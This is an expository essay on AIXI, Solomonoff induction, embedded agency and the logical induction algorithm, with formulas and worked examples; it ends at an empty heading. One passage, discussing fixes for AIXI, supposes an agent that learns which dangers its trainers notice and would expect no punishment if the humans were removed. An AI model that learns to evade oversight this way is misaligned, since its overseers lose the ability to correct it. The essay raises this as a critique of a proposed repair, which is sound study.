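# Logical induction as a step toward a naturalized AIXI and a theory of bounded reasoning

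## AIXI and the problem of an agent inside its own world

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 as an account of perfectly intelligent behaviour given unlimited computing power. Logical induction is a method by which a computer program assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, published it in 2016.

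Hutter's AIXI agent has unlimited computing power and stands outside the world it learns about, whereas every actual reasoner is a physical part of its world and has limited time. Some researchers have therefore hoped for a "naturalized AIXI", an equally general theory of an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it reasons about and no more powerful than that world. How much of such a theory logical induction supplies depends on what AIXI gets right and where it fails.

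### Prediction with every program at once

AIXI builds on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. A predictor sees a string of bits, one at a time, and has to give a probability for the next one. In Solomonoff induction every computer program counts as a hypothesis about the source of the bits, and shorter programs count for more. The probability of a string $x$ is

$$M(x)=\sum_{p:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

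Here $U$ is a fixed universal computer (one that can run any program), the sum is over every program $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. The sum does not separately count copies of a program that only add unused bits to the end. The probability that a 1 follows $x$ is $M(x1)/M(x)$. Suppose only two programs fit the string so far, a 20-bit program that continues it with a 1 and a 30-bit program that continues it with a 0. Their weights are $2^{-20}$ and $2^{-30}$, so the odds on a 1 are 1,024 to 1.

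*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) derives the weights' preference for simplicity rather than assuming it. The derivation starts by giving every program of some large length $L$ the same probability. A program that needs only $\ell$ bits leaves the other $L-\ell$ bits free to take any values without changing the output, so its variants make up a share of $2^{-\ell}$ of all programs of length $L$. This is also the probability of writing the program by flipping a coin for each bit.

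Mathematicians call $M$ the universal semimeasure. It is a semimeasure because some programs print for a while and then print nothing more, so the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 coming next add up to slightly less than one.

If a program of $K$ bits generates the sequence, the probability that Solomonoff's predictor $M$ assigns to the correct next bit falls short of 1 by amounts that total at most $K \ln 2$ over all time. For a 1,000-bit program, that total stays below 694 however long the sequence runs, so the probability assigned to the correct bit must converge to 1. A similar bound holds for sources that involve chance, if some program can compute their probabilities. The weakness of these bounds is that $K$ depends on the choice of universal computer $U$, and for any complicated string there is a universal computer on which a one-bit program prints it. Rathmanner and Hutter assume a "natural"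 machine without such built-in biases, but concede that nobody has rigorously defined "natural".

### From prediction to action

Hutter turned the predictor into an agent. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$; then the next cycle begins, up to a last cycle $m$. The hypotheses are now programs $q$ that take in the agent's actions and print observations and rewards. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write AIXI's choice like this:

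$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_m r_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum is Solomonoff's, which adds up the weights of all programs that would print exactly this series of observations and rewards in response to these actions. The series includes the past, so programs that contradict the agent's experience are excluded. The square brackets contain the total reward the agent would collect from now until the end. The alternating sums and maxima in the middle do the planning. Each sum averages over what the environment might do, and each maximum picks the agent's best action given everything it will have seen by then. The arg max on the far left returns the first action of the best plan. The formula has no separate term for exploration, so the agent gives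 up reward to experiment only when it expects the information to raise later rewards by enough to make up for the loss.

Hutter could prove less about this agent than Solomonoff had about the predictor. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) shows that the agent's predictions converge rapidly to the truth along the history it actually experiences, and that its policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter also proposed that AIXI is "universally optimal", a claim he expected to hold but did not prove.

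His own example shows why a stronger theorem is hard to prove. It involves two possible worlds. In the first, starting with action 0 leads to heaven, with a reward of 1 in every later cycle, and starting with action 1 leads to hell, with a reward of 0 forever. In the second, the two actions swap roles. No agent can tell which world it is in on its first move, so every agent's first move leads to hell in one of them. Both first moves are Pareto optimal within this pair of worlds, which suggests that Pareto optimality rules out little. Pure prediction has no such traps, because a wrong guess about the next bit does not change later bits.

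Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that AIXI does not always approach the best achievable value, even in the long run, because it explores too little to overcome the bias of its starting weights. An agent with an added drive to seek information can approach that value on average over time.

### How uncomputable AIXI is

No program can compute $M$, and Leike and Hutter give a short proof. If a program could compute $M$, another program could use it to print, at each step, a bit to which $M$ assigns a probability of at most one half. $M$ would then assign the first $t$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. But if the printing program has length $\ell$, it alone contributes $2^{-\ell}$ to that probability, which is a contradiction once $t$ exceeds $\ell$.

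Uncomputable quantities differ in how well they can be approximated. $M$ can be approximated from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell}$ whenever a program of length $\ell$ has printed $x$. The running total never falls, and it converges to the true value. Solomonoff's predictions are ratios of two such totals, so successive estimates of them can go up or down. They are still limit-computable, which means that some algorithm produces an endless series of guesses that converges to the right answer, but with no computable sign of when the guesses are close. Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit-computable, because an ordinary computer cannot even approximate anything that isn't.

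AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it for an unlimited future with discounted rewards, is not limit-computable, which would require an algorithm whose guesses eventually settle on AIXI's action. Leike and Hutter trace this to two causes. First, two actions may have exactly the same value, and an algorithm's estimates of those values can then keep changing order, so its choice never settles. Hutter's earlier remark that an algorithm can converge on AIXI's action therefore needs at least the assumption that there are no ties. Second, the original definition of value counts rewards only along histories that never end. The agent becomes limit-computable if value is defined step by step, so that rewards earned before an ending still count, and if any action within some small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best is accepted. Leike and Hutter's bounds do not settle whether the exactly optimal agent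 under the step-by-step definition is limit-computable.

Uncomputability makes AIXI impractical, but it also excludes AIXI from its own hypotheses, which is a problem for an agent that is supposed to understand its world. Those hypotheses are programs, and no program does what AIXI does. Hutter's technical definition is slightly broader and admits every environment whose probabilities an algorithm can approximate from below. This wider class includes the mixture over environments but not the agent that maximizes reward against the mixture. As Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, AIXI is harder to compute than the environments it considers.

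The convergence results all assume that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. This assumption fails when the environment contains a second AIXI, such as a trading partner or chess opponent, so the results do not apply there. Game theorists call the assumption a grain of truth, and reflective oracles are an attempt to satisfy it.

### The anvil

AIXI would have another problem even if a machine could run it. In Hutter's formal model, the agent and the environment are two computers with "mutually inaccessible work tapes". The environment reads the agent's actions and sends it observations and rewards, but cannot access the agent's working memory. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and body, because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy.

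A robot whose onboard computer runs a close approximation of AIXI might be able to drop an anvil on that computer. The robot would then stop working, but AIXI's hypotheses treat the drop as one more action, after which the environment keeps supplying observations and rewards. If a hypothesis of reasonable weight assigns a large reward to what follows the drop, the agent may judge the drop worthwhile. The later maxima in the action formula also assume that an intact AIXI with a complete and accurate memory will choose each future action. The agent therefore cannot represent milder damage to its memory or the benefit of a faster processor.

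In the dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, MIRI writer Rob Bensinger considers possible repairs, arguing his and Eliezer Yudkowsky's side against an invented defender of AIXI. One repair is to punish the robot whenever it comes near a danger. But the agent would learn which dangers its trainers notice. It would also learn that punishments follow when a human hand approaches a button, and would expect none if the humans were removed. Another repair is to let the hypotheses print a special symbol for death, but this takes extra bits. For any program that matches the robot's past and then predicts death, a shorter one matches the same past and predicts that experience continues, and the robot can't tell them apart from its experience so far.

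The best defense of AIXI is that it considers every computable pattern, including the reasoning of a person who understands anvils, so a program that reasons this way should eventually gain the most weight. Bensinger answers that a program gains weight only by predicting the agent's observations better than simpler programs do. In the anvil's case, the observation that would distinguish the programs comes too late to help the agent.

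This seems right about the anvil but somewhat overstated as a general claim. Bensinger concedes that a series like 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 can lead a Solomonoff predictor to expect an endless run of zeros. The universal semimeasure also gives some probability to programs that stop printing, so the hypotheses do allow, to some extent, for an end to experience. But AIXI has no way to use evidence about other bodies to predict the end of its own experience. People who have seen skulls break can infer what an anvil would do to their own, because they see themselves as the same kind of thing. AIXI can learn that smashed robots stop moving, but it has no hypothesis in which its own deliberation is the workings of a robot.

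### Why a time limit does not help

Hutter also described AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI that limits each program to $l$ bits and $t$ steps per cycle. Before it acts, AIXItl goes through every possible proof up to a fixed length and keeps the programs within the length limit that provably never overstate their expected reward. In each cycle it runs all of these for $t$ steps and carries out the action of the program with the highest reward estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl's estimates are at least as high as those of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof that it never overstates its expected reward. AIXItl takes on the order of $2^l \cdot t$ steps per cycle, after a set-up phase that is exponential in the length of the proofs. When $l$ is 100, $2^l$ is already about $10^{30}$.

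AIXItl is still not part of the world it models. It needs far more time than any program it examines, so it never examines a program equal to itself. *The Problem with AIXI* describes AIXItl as computable but too big for its own space of small programs. In Hutter's construction, however, the code of AIXItl is quite short, and it is the running time that exceeds the limit. AIXItl also keeps the separate tapes for agent and environment. The proofs it checks are about a program that exchanges actions and observations with an environment. They don't cover damage to the machine that runs AIXItl, so it is no better than AIXI at modeling what the anvil would do to it.

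A model can also remove the boundary between agent and environment completely. Wyeth and Hutter discuss a 2012 model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment's own tape. This model includes all the difficulties of being embedded, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

Demski and Garrabrant describe the general problem, which they call embedded agency, with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, seeing the screen and pressing the buttons. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change, and there is no comparable theory of agents like her. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than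 her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

### Knowing everything that follows

Because of her size, Emmy can be unsure what a given program will print. AIXI never has this uncertainty, because its formula takes every program's output as given, and it is unsure instead about which program its world is. Rathmanner and Hutter mention, as a success for Solomonoff induction, that it will come to recognize a sequence made of every 74th binary digit of π. It can do so because it has the output of the digit-computing program without spending time running it. To a reasoner with one second per digit, digits far enough out would be effectively random.

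Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about claims that the axioms already settle. If the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of π is 7, for example, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic by a very long calculation. Probability theory requires that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. Given the axioms, 1 + 1 = 2 implies every truth they settle, so the claim that the digit is 7 must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2. By the same rule, each of the nine false claims about the digit can be no more probable than 1 + 1 = 3. The theory therefore rules out giving each digit a probability of one in ten, as most people would.

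Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows. More evidence does not relax this demand. When someone computes the digit and goes from a probability of one in ten to certainty, the theory cannot describe the change as learning, because it assumes the person already knew the digit. Before the calculation, the person had logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not computed.

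The complaint is old. The statistician I. J. Good wrote of "dynamic" probabilities, which change through thinking alone, as when a chess player analyzes a position. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, observed in 1967 that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would need to compute it to obey the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. In the same year the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard, which holds people only to the logical connections they have come to know.

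The usual defence of the strict rule is that anyone who breaks it will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. But for the digit of π, only a bettor who has done the calculation can find those bets. The definition of a logical inductor builds on this observation and requires only that no efficient betting strategy can exploit the inductor's probabilities.

### What a naturalized AIXI would have to do

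The phrase "naturalized induction" comes from the online forum LessWrong, where Bensinger wrote the first version of the wiki entry *Naturalized induction* in January 2014 and argued for the idea in posts such as *Bridge Collapse* (2014). The entry defines the goal as a method of learning from data in which the reasoner treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world it describes. The opposite is "Cartesian" induction, and Solomonoff's is the standard example. The entry lists logical uncertainty and the amount of computation required as other aspects of the same larger problems, so the term is narrower than "naturalized AIXI", which also has to cover them.

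Five tests follow from the failures above and from the marks of an embedded agent.

1. Its hypotheses include itself and its equals. AIXI fails because it is harder to compute than anything it considers.
2. It handles logical uncertainty, with reasonable probabilities for the results of computations that it has not carried out. AIXI never faces the task.
3. It chooses actions. AIXI passes, and a pure predictor does not. The test is harder for an embedded agent, which may come to know what it is going to do. An action that it is certain not to take has probability zero, and as Demski and Garrabrant show, the usual formula for the expected result of that action then divides zero by zero.
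4. It locates itself in a physical world without a fixed boundary between input and output. This is the anvil test, and both AIXI and AIXItl fail it.
5. It has guarantees at a stated finite budget of computation. AIXItl passes after a fashion, with an astronomical budget and a guarantee that covers only programs able to prove their own forecasts.

The tests conflict with one another. An agent with limited computing resources inside a large world cannot store even one complete and correct description of that world, so the truth is missing from its hypotheses. Solomonoff's guarantee, like most others in the Bayesian tradition, assumes that the truth is among them.

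## Logical induction: beliefs set as market prices

Logical induction requires that nobody with limited computing time can keep making money forever by betting against the reasoner's beliefs. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) state this requirement precisely and give an algorithm that provably meets it. The truth does not need to be among the reasoner's hypotheses.

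### Sentences as shares

The theory treats probabilities as prices. Each sentence φ of a formal language has a share that pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A reasoner that gives φ a probability of 0.75 on day $n$, written $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)=0.75$, offers to buy or sell shares of φ that day at 75 cents each. The sentence can be about whole numbers, the output of a long computation, or the reasoner's own prices.

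A belief state is a finite list of sentences with their prices, and any sentence not on the list has a price of zero. The reasoner writes a new list every day, and a market, in this theory, is any endless sequence of such lists that a program can compute. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a large spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. Writing the beliefs down separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out with more time. Most people know that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but if the sum had fourteen ones, they would have to count. A reasoner can give the sentence "the long sum is even" a price of 0.5 on one day and 1 on the next.

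New facts come from a deductive process, a program that lists more and more proved sentences. $D_n$ is the finite set it has listed by day $n$. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most $n$ characters. Another example is a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a database. The reasoner aims to set accurate prices well before the proofs arrive. The sentences could also describe the pixels of a webcam image, with the deductive process reporting each frame as it comes in, and a single market could price both empirical and mathematical claims.

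### Traders

A trader is a program that writes a trading strategy each day. The strategy is a formula that gives the number of shares to buy, for whatever prices the reasoner sets that day. A negative number means selling. The strategy for day $n$ has the form

$$T_n=\sum_j \xi_j\,\bigl(\varphi_j-\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_j)\bigr)$$

Here $\xi_j$ is the number of shares of sentence $\varphi_j$, and it can depend on today's prices and all earlier ones. The bracket is the value of one share minus its price. Every trade is therefore worth zero at the day's prices, and a trader profits only if the sentences' truth values differ from those prices.

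Traders may build the quantities $\xi_j$ from prices and fractions by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and taking reciprocals in a form that avoids division by zero. Every such formula is continuous, so a very small change in prices changes the order only very slightly. A trader is efficient if it computes its strategy for day $n$ in a number of steps polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^5$. An efficient trader can therefore use more computation on later days, but the limit grows only polynomially.

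One efficient trader compares the price of φ with that of its double negation, "it is not the case that not φ", which always has the same truth value. The trader buys shares of the cheaper sentence and sells the same number of shares of the more expensive one. That number equals the price difference in dollars. If φ costs 40 cents and its double negation costs 60 cents, the trader buys 0.2 shares of φ for 8 cents and sells 0.2 shares of the double negation for 12 cents. The holdings cancel whether or not φ is true, so the trader keeps 4 cents.

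### What counts as beating the market

Most of a trader's shares may be in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted, so the theory assigns the shares a separate value in each plausible world. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day $n$ if it makes everything in $D_n$ true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

This is a weak requirement. In a plausible world, a particular digit of π may be both 7 and 8 until the deductive process lists something that rules this out, because seeing the contradiction takes arithmetic. The requirement is weak so that it can be checked. No program can check in general whether a set of claims is consistent with arithmetic, but a finite truth table is enough to check whether a world is plausible for the purposes of a given portfolio.

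Let $\mathbb{W}(T)$ be the value of a trade in world $\mathbb{W}$, with each true sentence worth one dollar and each false one worth nothing. A trader exploits the market if the set

$$\Bigl\{\mathbb{W}\Bigl(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Bigr)\ :\ n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\ \text{plausible on day } n\Bigr\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, some fixed sum covers the trader's worst plausible loss on every day, and its best plausible gain grows without limit.

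Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The deductive process lists the sentence on day 100. Until then, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, so the trader could be down as much as $49.50. From day 100 on, every share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader exploits the market by gaining another 50 cents each day without limit.

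A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ on its own. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost 5 dollars. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", the shares are together worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no trader that runs in polynomial time exploits it. Such a market is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time mainly for mathematical convenience. A stricter limit on the traders would give a cruder inductor that takes less time to run.

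### How this weakens the Dutch book argument

The criterion adapts Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti's argument that someone whose beliefs violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Philosophers call such a set a Dutch book. For example, if someone prices a bet that pays a dollar on heads and another that pays a dollar on tails at a third of a dollar each, a bookie can buy both for about 67 cents and collect a dollar.

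A limited reasoner can't be expected to avoid every Dutch book. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the observation that de Finetti's bookie can make a Dutch book by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Under the logical induction criterion, the bookie has to find the bets in polynomial time, and the reasoner may lose money to any bookie as long as the total stays finite.

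The new criterion is stricter than the Dutch book criterion in one respect. A Dutch book must profit in every case, whereas a trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are unlimited. Suppose the axioms neither prove nor disprove φ, and the market prices φ at zero forever. A trader that takes a free share of φ every day has no sure profit, so there is no Dutch book. But the trader still exploits the market, because it can't lose money and, in some plausible world where φ is true, its shares are worth a dollar for every day that has passed.

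De Finetti's argument was meant to justify probability theory for ideal reasoners. *Market Logic I*, a later post on LessWrong, argues that the logical induction criterion does not do the same for limited reasoners, because its definition already assumes classical logic. The prices of φ and "not φ" come to add up to a dollar because exactly one of them pays out in every plausible world. An earlier draft of the theory got the same result with a rule that let traders exchange a fifth of a share of each sentence for 20 cents. If the sentences were priced at 50 and 45 cents, the two fifths would cost only 19 cents, so traders would push the prices up until they added up to a dollar.

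According to the same post, Sam Eisenstat has privately worked out a version that uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false. There, the two prices need not add up to a dollar. Andrew Critch, one of Garrabrant's co-authors, makes a related point more favourably in his slides on *Logical Induction*, which is that nobody has to build the laws of probability into the prices, because the prices come to follow whatever rules settle the bets.

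The objection seems correct, but its effect here is limited. De Finetti's bets also pay out by classical logic. The choice between the two logics makes no difference to the question of what a terminating program prints, since under both, the output either is 7 or isn't.

### Prices that defeat a single trader

Garrabrant and colleagues' logical induction algorithm (LIA) has three parts: MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm. MarketMaker sets prices at which a given trader can gain almost nothing.

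The idea goes back at least to 2005, when Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, studied a game about a series of yes-or-no events. In each round a player called Skeptic announces a continuous function $S(p)$, the size of his bet on the event if the forecast is $p$. A second player, Forecaster, then chooses $p$, and the event happens or doesn't. Forecaster can always prevent Skeptic from gaining. If $S(p)$ is zero for some $p$, Forecaster announces that $p$ and there is no bet. If $S$ is positive everywhere, Forecaster announces 1, and if it is negative everywhere, 0. These are the only cases, because a continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero.

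Vovk and colleagues also tested this on a computer. They started from a betting strategy that profits from miscalibrated forecasts and located the zero of $S$ by halving the interval ten times. On 1,000 random bits, the forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which stays close to the proportion of ones so far. When 1,000 zeros followed, the forecasts dropped fairly quickly. During the 1,000 ones after that, they paused around 0.5 and then climbed back toward 1.

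MarketMaker has a harder problem because a trader can deal in many sentences at once, and its demand for one may depend on the price of another. If the strategy involves $k$ sentences, a list of their prices is a point in a $k$-dimensional cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. The proof uses a price-adjustment map on this cube:

$$\text{fix}(\mathbb{V})(\varphi)=\max\bigl(0,\ \min\bigl(1,\ \mathbb{V}(\varphi)+T_n[\varphi](\mathbb{V})\bigr)\bigr)$$

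$\mathbb{V}(\varphi)$ is the current price of φ, and $T_n[\varphi](\mathbb{V})$ is the number of shares of φ that the trader would buy at prices $\mathbb{V}$. The map raises the price of whatever the trader buys, lowers the price of whatever it sells, and keeps every price between 0 and 1. The proof only needs prices that the map leaves unchanged, so it doesn't matter that adding a number of shares to a price makes no economic sense, which Garrabrant and colleagues more or less acknowledge.

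Brouwer's fixed point theorem says that every continuous map from such a cube to itself has a fixed point. Prices don't change there, so for each sentence the trader either doesn't trade, buys at a price of 1, or sells at a price of 0. A share is always worth between 0 and 1 dollars, so the trader cannot gain in any world.

The theorem gives no method for finding the fixed point, whose prices may be irrational. MarketMaker therefore searches through all belief states, whose prices are always fractions, until it finds one where the trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. For each candidate, it checks all $2^k$ ways of making the $k$ sentences true or false. The search must end because the trader's best possible gain varies continuously with the prices and is at most zero at the fixed point. The gain therefore stays below $2^{-n}$ in a small region around that point, and every such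 region contains prices that are fractions. Over all days, the trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or one dollar.

MarketMaker can do this without mathematical insight or the deductive process because it has the trader's entire demand formula before it sets a price.

### Two traders and their budgets

MarketMaker handles a crowd of traders by adding their strategies together, with weights, and treating the sum as a single trader. Suppose trader A has weight 1/2 and buys $10(0.8-p)$ shares of a sentence whose price is $p$. Trader B has weight 1/4 and buys $10(0.2-p)$ shares. A buys whenever the price is below 80 cents, and B sells whenever it is above 20 cents. Their combined demand is

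$$\tfrac12\cdot 10(0.8-p)+\tfrac14\cdot 10(0.2-p)=4.5-7.5p$$

This is zero at $p=0.6$. At that price A orders two shares and B sells four, so after weighting, A buys one share and B sells one. The price is an average of A's 80 cents and B's 20 cents, with A counting twice as much as B. If the deductive process then lists the sentence, A's share is worth a dollar and A gains 40 cents. B pays out a dollar on a share it sold for 60 cents, so it loses 40 cents.

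MarketMaker protects the market only against the traders' combined trades. In the example, if B kept losing forever, A could keep gaining forever and so exploit the market, even though the two together broke even. Budgeter prevents this by limiting how much each trader can lose.

With a budget of $b$ dollars, a trader has $b$ plus the value of its earlier trades left to lose, and this amount differs from world to world. Budgeter compares it with the possible loss on today's trade and multiplies the trade by

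$$\min_{\mathbb{W}\ \text{plausible}}\ \frac{1}{\max\Bigl(1,\ \dfrac{-\mathbb{W}(T_n)}{b+\mathbb{W}\bigl(\sum_{i<n}T_i\bigr)}\Bigr)}$$

The factor is 1 if the trader can afford the trade in every plausible world. Otherwise, it shrinks the trade until the trader can afford it in all of them. Once the trades, before shrinking, would have used up the budget in some plausible world, Budgeter cancels all the trader's later trades.

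Suppose A and B each start with a budget of 2 dollars, counted before weighting. B could lose 1.60 dollars on its four shares, which leaves it 40 cents to risk. On the second day, both traders apply the same formulas to a new sentence. With only 40 cents, B sells less than its formula calls for, and the price at which the two traders' demands cancel rises from 60 cents to about 73. This bet commits the rest of B's budget, so B cannot trade from the third day on. The price of the next such sentence is then 80 cents, where A's formula calls for no trade.

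A proof can also raise the amount a trader can risk. Before the first sentence had a proof, A could have lost the 1.20 dollars it paid for two shares, so it had only 80 cents left to risk. The proof rules out the worlds in which the sentence is false, so A can then risk 2.80 dollars, its original budget plus its winnings of 80 cents before weighting. Budgeter is the only part of LIA's pricing procedure that checks what the deductive process has listed, although a trader may run a proof search of its own.

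In LIA, winnings allow a trader to place larger orders but do not enlarge its orders automatically. Wealth affects price more directly in an example from *Market Logic I*. Alice stakes 70 cents on a good whose price can never exceed a dollar, and Bob stakes 30 cents against it. The price settles at 70 cents, so Alice buys exactly one share from Bob. The 70 cents Bob receives and his own 30 cents cover the dollar he may have to pay. The price in dollars equals the fraction of the money that is on Alice's side.

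### Every efficient trader at once

TradingFirm combines all efficient traders into one. No general method can tell whether a program runs in polynomial time, so TradingFirm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day $n$ it runs each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows, and if the program doesn't output a valid strategy in that time, its order counts as zero. This makes every trader on the list efficient, and every efficient trader appears on it at least once. The $k$th trader joins on day $k$, so the firm combines only $n$ traders on day $n$.

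Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a successful trader will need. TradingFirm therefore includes each trader once for every whole-dollar budget $b$, with weight $2^{-k-b}$:

$$\text{TradingFirm}_n=\sum_{k}\sum_{b}2^{-k-b}\cdot\text{Budgeter}_n(b,\ \text{trader } k)$$

The sum over budgets has infinitely many terms, but on any given day all sufficiently large budgets place no constraint on the trader, so a program can merge those copies into a single term. The copies of trader $k$ have a total weight of $2^{-k}$, which is 1/2 for the first trader and 1/4 for the second, as in the example of A and B. When the trader's worst plausible loss reaches one dollar, the copy with a one-dollar budget drops out, and half of the trader's total weight remains. Each further dollar of worst plausible loss halves the remaining weight.

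On day $n$, LIA runs TradingFirm on the earlier prices to get the combined strategy, and then runs MarketMaker to find prices at which that strategy gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars. These prices are LIA's beliefs for that day.

The proof that no efficient trader exploits LIA is by contradiction. Suppose the $k$th trader does. Its losses have a limit, so there is some budget $b$ that it never exhausts. The copy with that budget makes the same trades as the original from day $k$ onward. Missing the first $k-1$ days changes the result by only a finite amount, so the copy's possible gains are also unlimited. Every other copy can lose at most its own budget, and with the weights included these losses add up to at most $\sum_{k'}\sum_{b'}2^{-k'-b'}\,b'=2$ dollars. If $G$ is the copy's gain in some plausible world, then in that world

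$$\text{the firm's gain}\ \ge\ 2^{-k-b}\,G-2$$

Since $G$ has no upper limit, neither does the firm's gain. But MarketMaker keeps the firm's total gain below one dollar in every world, which is a contradiction.

The argument works for any deductive process, so a computable logical inductor always exists. It also limits how much a trader can win. Since the firm gains less than one dollar, $G$ is less than $3\cdot 2^{k+b}$ dollars. For the tenth trader on the list with a budget of 5 dollars, that limit is 98,304 dollars. A useful trader could be much further down the list, so the market may make very large errors before its prices reflect the pattern that trader exploits.

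### A sentence about its own price

The proof needs continuity to apply Brouwer's theorem, but the requirement is more than a technical convenience, as the following example shows. Let χ be a sentence that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. Arithmetic can express χ because a program outputs the prices, and a standard construction of Gödel's lets a sentence refer to itself.

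Suppose a trader could buy one share of χ if the price is below 50 cents and sell one share otherwise. If the price is 49 cents, χ is true, and the trader gains 51 cents. If the price is 50 cents, χ is false, and the trader keeps the 50 cents it received. The trader gains at least 50 cents at any price, and there is a new sentence of this kind every day. It can therefore keep making this profit, with limited risk if it waits for each bet to settle before making the next, so no market could satisfy a criterion that allowed this trader.

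A continuous trader has to change its order gradually as the price changes. It might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and move evenly from buying to selling in between. At 50 cents it does nothing. At 49.9 cents χ is true, but the trader buys only a tenth of a share and gains about 5 cents. A trader with a steeper formula forces the price closer to 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of an endless series of such sentences converge to 50 cents.

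If the threshold in the sentences is 80 cents, the prices converge to 80 cents. They end up so close that efficient traders can tell only that a given price looks 80 percent likely to be below the threshold. If it looked likelier, traders would buy the sentence and push its price up. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80 percent at ten tomorrow morning. Being confident that the claim is true would make it false, and vice versa, so the sensible answer is around 80 percent.

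Continuity would not help if a trader could compute today's price itself. The trader could then place a fixed order to buy or sell one share, which is trivially continuous, and win every time. A logical inductor's prices must therefore take more than polynomial time to compute.

Continuity arguably hides the problem without solving it. The statistician Philip Dawid had used the same trick against all forecasters, with a sequence in which each event happens exactly when its forecast is below 0.5. Vovk and colleagues acknowledge that no deterministic forecaster is well calibrated on this sequence if the calibration test can separate forecasts below 0.5 from the rest. Their own forecasts approach 0.5, and an observer who can read them only to a finite number of decimal places detects no bias, but one who can read them exactly would. Garrabrant and colleagues accept a similar limit and argue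 that something like continuity is necessary for a market to have accurate beliefs about itself.

At least two other methods give up the same precision. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, allows bets that jump as the forecast changes, but lets the forecaster choose its forecast at random. He derives this version from the continuous one by smoothing the bets, and shows that for a yes-or-no event the forecaster needs to randomize between at most two forecasts. *Market Logic I* allows a trader to switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, provided that at exactly 50 cents it accepts any order in between.

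### Traders that cannot predict

Like Solomonoff induction, LIA goes through an endless list of programs, gives less weight to those further down, and reduces the influence of those that do badly. But a program in Solomonoff's mixture has to predict every bit of the data, and one wrong bit eliminates it. A trader in LIA can respond to the prices that all the traders have jointly produced, and it can specialize in exploiting a single kind of mistake. If φ costs 40 cents and "not φ" costs 35, a trader can buy both for 75 cents and is guaranteed to get a dollar back. It can do this without estimating whether φ is true or even interpreting what φ says.

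This makes the traders small, which matters for a reasoner that cannot hold a complete model of its world. No trader has to contain the whole truth about arithmetic. One might correct prices that violate a rule of logic, while another bets that a program that has always printed even numbers will keep doing so. The deductive process gives LIA what amounts to a list of facts about numbered statements, for example that statement 8,517 is false and that either 92,305 or 19,666 is true. The prices come to reflect whichever theory these facts come from, such as Peano arithmetic or set theory.

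LIA is too slow to be one of its own traders, just as AIXI is too hard to compute to be one of its own hypotheses. But AIXI can describe its world only through those hypotheses, whereas LIA can assign a probability to any sentence in its language, including sentences about LIA, since LIA is a program.

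## What a logical inductor is proved to learn

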